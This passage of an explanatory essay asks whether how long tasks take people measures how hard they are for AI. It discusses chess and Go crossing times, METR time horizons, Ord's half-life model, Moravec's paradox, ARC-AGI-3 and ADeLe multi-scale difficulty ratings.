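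In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied a crude biological scale to the dispute. The encephalization quotient compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Either side can use these scores to support its view, because the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), while the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

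Alexander also looked at the brain volumes of 46 men, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap of 450. By his figures for chimpanzees, the smallest of those brains was between 550 and 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's, though he thought the two gaps were about equal. He called brain size a very weak measure, and it is probably weaker still within one species.

### How long machines took to pass people

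AI Impacts (2020) also measured the human range by estimating how long programs took to go from the level of a beginner or untrained person to matching or passing the best human players, or a trained person.

| Task | From first attempt to weak human level | From weak to strong human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
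| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (about 1956–1994) |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | about 0 years | about 21 years, to high professional level |
| ImageNet, recognising objects in photographs | over 14 years | 3 years |

If the gap between the village idiot and Einstein were tiny, the times in the last column should be much shorter than those in the middle one. This is true only for ImageNet. Yudkowsky has since written that he underestimated the gap. He added that AI crossed it in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI arguably reached the village idiot's level only with models released in 2024.

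The most detailed figures are for chess, and on these figures programs improved at about the same rate inside the human range as above it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) tracks programs from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to 2902 in 2006, just above the best human rating of 2882. They gained an average of 43 points a year over that period, and 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. The early ratings are doubtful because they come from a graph that cites no sources.

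The other dates also involve judgement. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on experts' informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely entered human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives an estimate of 38 years, but the figure could be as low as 33. StarCraft came out in 1998 with a computer opponent that could see information hidden from human players (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), so its skill is hard to compare with a person's.

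The choice of milestones matters even more. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. By September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to champion, but only about six months to get there from their first win over a professional.

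### Why the times differ

Alexander suggests that weak human players may be about as bad at chess as possible. The human brain does very complicated calculations to catch a ball, but most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child with a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds an extremely slow one out of blocks inside the game. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and some get much better access to their brain's abilities than others.

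This would explain why chess programs started at beginner level and took decades to reach the top. It might also explain why computers took more than 14 years to reach an untrained person's score on ImageNet, since evolution had made even untrained people very good at seeing. That figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses matches the picture. But Alexander saw driving, which also relies on vision and movement, as a counterexample. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

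Alexander also considered whether machines spend so long in the human range because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car may react instantly but handle ice badly. Averaging the two would put it among human drivers, although no human drives like that. He found it surprising that the average would fall in the human range so often. One of his readers replied that people hold contests between humans and computers only when both have a chance, so nobody holds one for adding up a million numbers. AI Impacts' five tasks may therefore overstate how long machines usually take to cross the human range.

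Another reader blamed the slow progress of early chess programs on their method, which was to try all possible sequences of moves to a certain depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further takes 30 times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, they take almost ten years to gain that one extra move. Strong human players rule out most moves at a glance, and AlphaGo improved so quickly partly because it learned to do something similar. Slow progress from weak to strong play can therefore mean that the method was poor, not that the gap is large for every method.

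### Recent crossings and the effect of money

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than it did in chess. Google DeepMind began trying to solve mathematical problems with AI in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In early 2026, models working with varying amounts of human help solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a set of research questions. Quanta compares the first result to entering an ambitious university course and the second to finishing graduate school.

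Gowers had asked why mathematicians can find proofs at all. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro has since twice solved a problem on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September 2026, only 14 months after the Olympiad results.

Those 14 months cover only the top of the human range, since school Olympiad medallists are far better at mathematics than most adults. Computers also have no obvious date when they reached the bottom of the range. They were better than people at long multiplication in the 1940s, but for decades afterwards they couldn't reliably solve a word problem from a primary school textbook.

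Money and hardware also explain part of the speed. OpenAI's attempt on Navier–Stokes cost far more than anybody spent on an early chess program. Even in chess, computers became much faster during the crossing. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists a program rated 1631 on a 4 MHz processor in 1984, and programs passing the best humans on a 1,200 MHz processor in 2005. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of chess programs' rating gains to faster computers and the rest to better programming.

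Suppose crossing the human range on some task takes 24 doublings of computing power, a factor of about 17 million. If computing power doubles every two years, the crossing takes 48 years. If investors pay for a doubling every six months, it takes 12 years. The range is equally wide in both cases, so years alone can't measure its width. Counting the computing power, researchers' time and data needed for each improvement would be a better measure, but the result would still apply only to that type of program.

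When programs take a long time to go from weak to strong human performance at a task, that is good evidence that those programs needed many separate improvements to get there. Chess programs took a long time, which makes it hard to believe that the human range is a tiny part of every scale. Fast progress is harder to interpret, because it could come from a narrow human range, more spending, a better method, or training on what people had already written. None of these times shows what share of problems lies inside the human range. By 2020 the best chess program was 676 rating points above the highest human rating, but nobody knows how many problems outside chess an equally large improvement would solve.

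## Human effort as a measure of difficulty for machines

The most direct way to test whether human effort measures difficulty for machines is to time people on a range of tasks, give machines the same tasks, and see whether the machines fail more often on the ones that take people longer. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has done this for software tasks since 2025. Many forecasts of AI progress rely on its results, so they depend on the claim being at least roughly true for software.

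### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The measurement has five steps.

1. Collect tasks that a computer can score automatically. The first version had 170, lasting from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster.
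2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. METR uses the geometric mean, under which one hour and four hours average to two hours.
3. Run each model about eight times on every task.
4. Fit a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* and β are numbers chosen to match the results as closely as possible.
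5. Read the horizons off the curve. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the time at which the same curve gives 0.8. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

Fitting success against the logarithm of human time means that only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from one minute to two makes as much difference as going from one hour to two.

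Kwa and colleagues found a 50 per cent horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count work as one long task if people could easily divide it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

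This restriction matters because the time a person needs for repetitive work can be a very poor measure of how hard that work is for a machine. A person would need about twelve days to solve a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but a small, cheap model solved it without error when it had to produce only one move at a time.

### How well human time predicts success

Across the whole set of tasks, human time is a good measure of difficulty for the models. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success. The models also tended to fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. But they were all neural networks that had learned mostly from human writing, so these results are weak evidence about minds with a different origin.

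The longest task took people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and even a rough measure will predict success over a range that wide. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at narrower ranges, using 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it and each model's ability from which tasks it passed, then compared the difficulties with the time people took.

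Tasks that took people longer were harder for models overall, but human time made hardly any difference among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, near the low end of this range, so a later model that was only slightly better could have a horizon near the high end.

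METR's chart seems to be a good measure of models' general ability at these software tasks, even where the minutes are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling.

Measurements in human time are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, requires enough tasks that it fails. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence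 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

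These results suggest that hours of coding and hours of judgement are different units of difficulty. The judgement results are harder to interpret than the coding results because people also decide what counts as good judgement. A machine with sound but unfamiliar standards might score badly on the philosophical arguments, but this is less likely to explain all of its useless test designs.

### Whose time, and on which tasks

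How long a task takes depends heavily on which person does it. When Kwa and colleagues took real repairs from METR's own software, outside contractors, who were skilled but didn't know the code, needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, which is a fair comparison with a model that starts without any background. But this time includes both thinking and getting familiar with the work, and experts can avoid much of the familiarization.

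Another problem is that the human times average only successful attempts, which made up just 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Systematic errors in human times as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

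Some measurements of human effort depend partly on language models. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which calculates horizons for a different set of machine-learning tasks, METR let people use language models on some of its longest tasks. WeirdML instead uses a language model to estimate how long an AI researcher would need without such help. A single curve fits the results well, which is encouraging, but the estimates may partly reflect which tasks are hard for language models.

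Human time also predicts success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found a low correlation between human time and success at understanding videos. They also cite research by Matthias Mertens and others that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

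Some software tasks are also "messier" than others, for example because they are unfamiliar or the situation changes while the model is working. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 such features and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long. Models improved at a similar rate on both kinds.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varied much more by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026),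 adds success rates of 72 per cent for technical questions and 29 per cent for building environments to train and test models.

The breakdown by type doesn't hold task length constant, so some of the difference may come from monitoring jobs being shorter. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. Even so, the type of work is probably a better predictor of an agent's success than whether the work would take three hours or six.

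These rates imply a 50 per cent horizon of less than about three hours, when METR had already estimated one model's horizon at more than 16 hours, the longest it could measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's figures show METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He blames automatic scoring, which favours tasks with clear answers. He is right that the two sets of numbers aren't interchangeable, but OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to delegate and know their own code, so their hours are probably closer to those of a maintainer than those of a contractor.

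### Tasks as chains of steps

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. It assumes that a task is a chain of steps, that a model has the same small chance of failing at each one, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. Under these assumptions, the model's success rate has a half-life. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 12.5 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task.

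If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. The 99 per cent horizon is about 0.0145*h*, so a model with a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours could do only four-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability.

If Ord's model were exactly right, it would strongly support the yardstick claim. The time a task takes humans would measure how many steps it has, and minds would differ only in how often they made a mistake, so every mind would find the same tasks hardest.

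METR's results can test the prediction about the 80 per cent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.5, on its original set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
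| o3 | 92 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

Ord's model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. This prediction is too high every time, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it is more than three times too high. Kwa and colleagues found the same tendency in earlier AI models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

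One likely cause is that tasks that take people the same time differ in difficulty for machines. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on how long people take, GPT-5 would have a 40 to 63 per cent chance of success on each of these tasks. Six attempts at the same task would then all give the same result at most 7 per cent of the time, but they did so on about two-thirds of the tasks.

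Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the models and tasks. For 83 per cent of the pairs of model and task, every run had the same result. A standard curve based only on human time predicted about 60 per cent.

Differences in failure rates between tasks can also explain a low 80 per cent horizon. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Each task follows Ord's formula exactly, but the model's 50 per cent horizon is 97 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is only about 20 minutes. The formula would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 31 minutes from a 50 per cent horizon of 97. So Ord could be right about each task even if human time were a poor guide to which tasks are hard for the model.

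OpenAI's figures provide another rough test of Ord's formula. If the longer tasks take twice as long as the shorter ones, and the chance of failure per unit of time is constant, the success rate on the longer tasks should be the square of the rate on the shorter ones. A rate of 46 per cent should therefore fall to 21 per cent, but OpenAI reports 35 per cent. In March the rate should have fallen from 23 per cent to 5 per cent, but it fell only to 13 per cent. Agents did better on long tasks than the formula predicts, though researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well.

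Another possible cause is that models can recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that a version of GPT-4 had repeated an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. If models often correct their errors, one error need not ruin a task, and the number of steps matters less than whether the model detects its errors.

The fitted curve may also be partly responsible. METR reads both horizons from one curve, so success on a few very long tasks can flatten it and keep the 80 per cent horizon low, even if the model has also improved on short tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Too much regularisation would also flatten the curve.

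But Nguyen and Fithian tried more flexible curves and found that they hardly changed the fit for the strongest models. The shape of METR's curve is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap for recent models, though Nguyen and Fithian used data from the larger set of tasks, while the Opus figures came from the original set.

Faulty tasks could also have a large effect. If a model failed 16 per cent of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear instruction or a bug in the scoring program, and otherwise followed Ord's formula, its 80 per cent horizon would be 0.09 times its 50 per cent horizon. METR found the same ratio for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody has shown that 16 per cent is the right figure, but METR says that faulty tasks would make horizons at very high success rates especially unreliable.

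We can't tell from one model's two horizons which of these causes matters most. The repeated runs are better evidence, and they show that some tasks are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard, even though people need about the same time for both. The same might be true of individual people, but to test this, researchers would need a person to attempt the same task six times without remembering the earlier attempts.

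### Easy for people, hard for machines

The tasks so far are all desk work. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. People don't notice most of the work their brains do in perception, so human time leaves it out. Nguyen and Fithian say that a similar scale for robots would be useful, but that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for it.

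ARC-AGI-3 is a more recent example that doesn't involve a body. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that people can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games won.

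Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models on equal terms. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. Much of the remaining difficulty was apparently in keeping track of what had already happened. People have a similar problem when they can multiply 317 by 913 on paper but not in their heads.

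This gap between people and machines was clearly temporary. But it is a biased example, because the designers wanted games that were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues point out that the questions in many benchmarks are chosen this way. Tests chosen because models do badly on them will usually show a large gap at first, which is likely to shrink once developers know about it. The initial gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much difficulty differs between people and machines on ordinary tasks.

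Models can also reach today's software horizon in another type of work without narrowing the ratio between the two horizons. METR found similar exponential growth in several types of work, but with very different horizons. Suppose the horizon for one type of work is 100 times shorter than for software, and both double every four months. Models would reach today's software horizon in that work in about 27 months, but the software horizon would still be 100 times longer because it would have grown at the same rate.

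Someone forecasting when machines will be able to do a certain job can treat this gap as a delay of 27 months. But it is a lasting problem for the claim that human effort measures difficulty for machines, because two tasks that take people equally long would still differ greatly in difficulty for machines. That difference would end only if machines started to improve faster at the lagging type of work than at software, or became so good at both that nobody could measure it.

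### Using more than one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we shouldn't expect such differences to disappear. They call an intelligence familiar if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and strange if they don't. A strange intelligence might have an insight that no human could and then make a mistake that few humans would, even within the same subject.

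GPT-6.2 Astra may be a recent example. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi says that it solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wants. People who can solve research problems can nearly always understand a simple request, but if Zvi is right, we can't assume the same of a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that no single number can measure general intelligence without arbitrary choices. Calculating one requires dividing all intellectual work into types, weighting each type, scoring performance on each, and combining the scores. Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in judgement, while a person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, they tie at 65. The machine leads by 70 to 64 if mathematics counts for 60 per cent, but the person leads by 66 to 60 if judgement does.

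If one mind is better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever the weights. A single number can also be useful for a limited purpose. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives each model one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and it predicts success at software tasks fairly well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against extending such a ranking to every kind of mind and task, where there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

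They conclude that a ridiculous mistake on an easy question doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that it has the other abilities that go with a high score in people. Both conclusions follow from giving up the yardstick claim, because inferring otherwise would require assuming that how hard a task is for people shows how hard it is for a machine.

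An alternative is to measure several kinds of difficulty separately. In 2025 Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A question about an obscure chemical might need a lot of knowledge but very little reasoning.

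The researchers had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests on 18 scales, using written descriptions of every level. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the same idea as METR's time horizon, but it gives each model 18 numbers instead of one.

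Using the ratings, the researchers could predict with about 88 per cent accuracy whether GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B would answer a question correctly. That is less impressive if a model gets most questions right, since always predicting success for a model that answers 80 per cent correctly would be 80 per cent accurate. More importantly, predictions based on the ratings were better than those from strong statistical methods that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on types of test not included in the training data.

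This is good evidence that a machine's failures can be predictable even when they don't follow a single order of difficulty. But people wrote the descriptions of the 18 demands, so if some feature people don't notice made questions hard for a machine, none of the scales would measure it directly. Researchers would see only that their predictions kept failing on certain questions.
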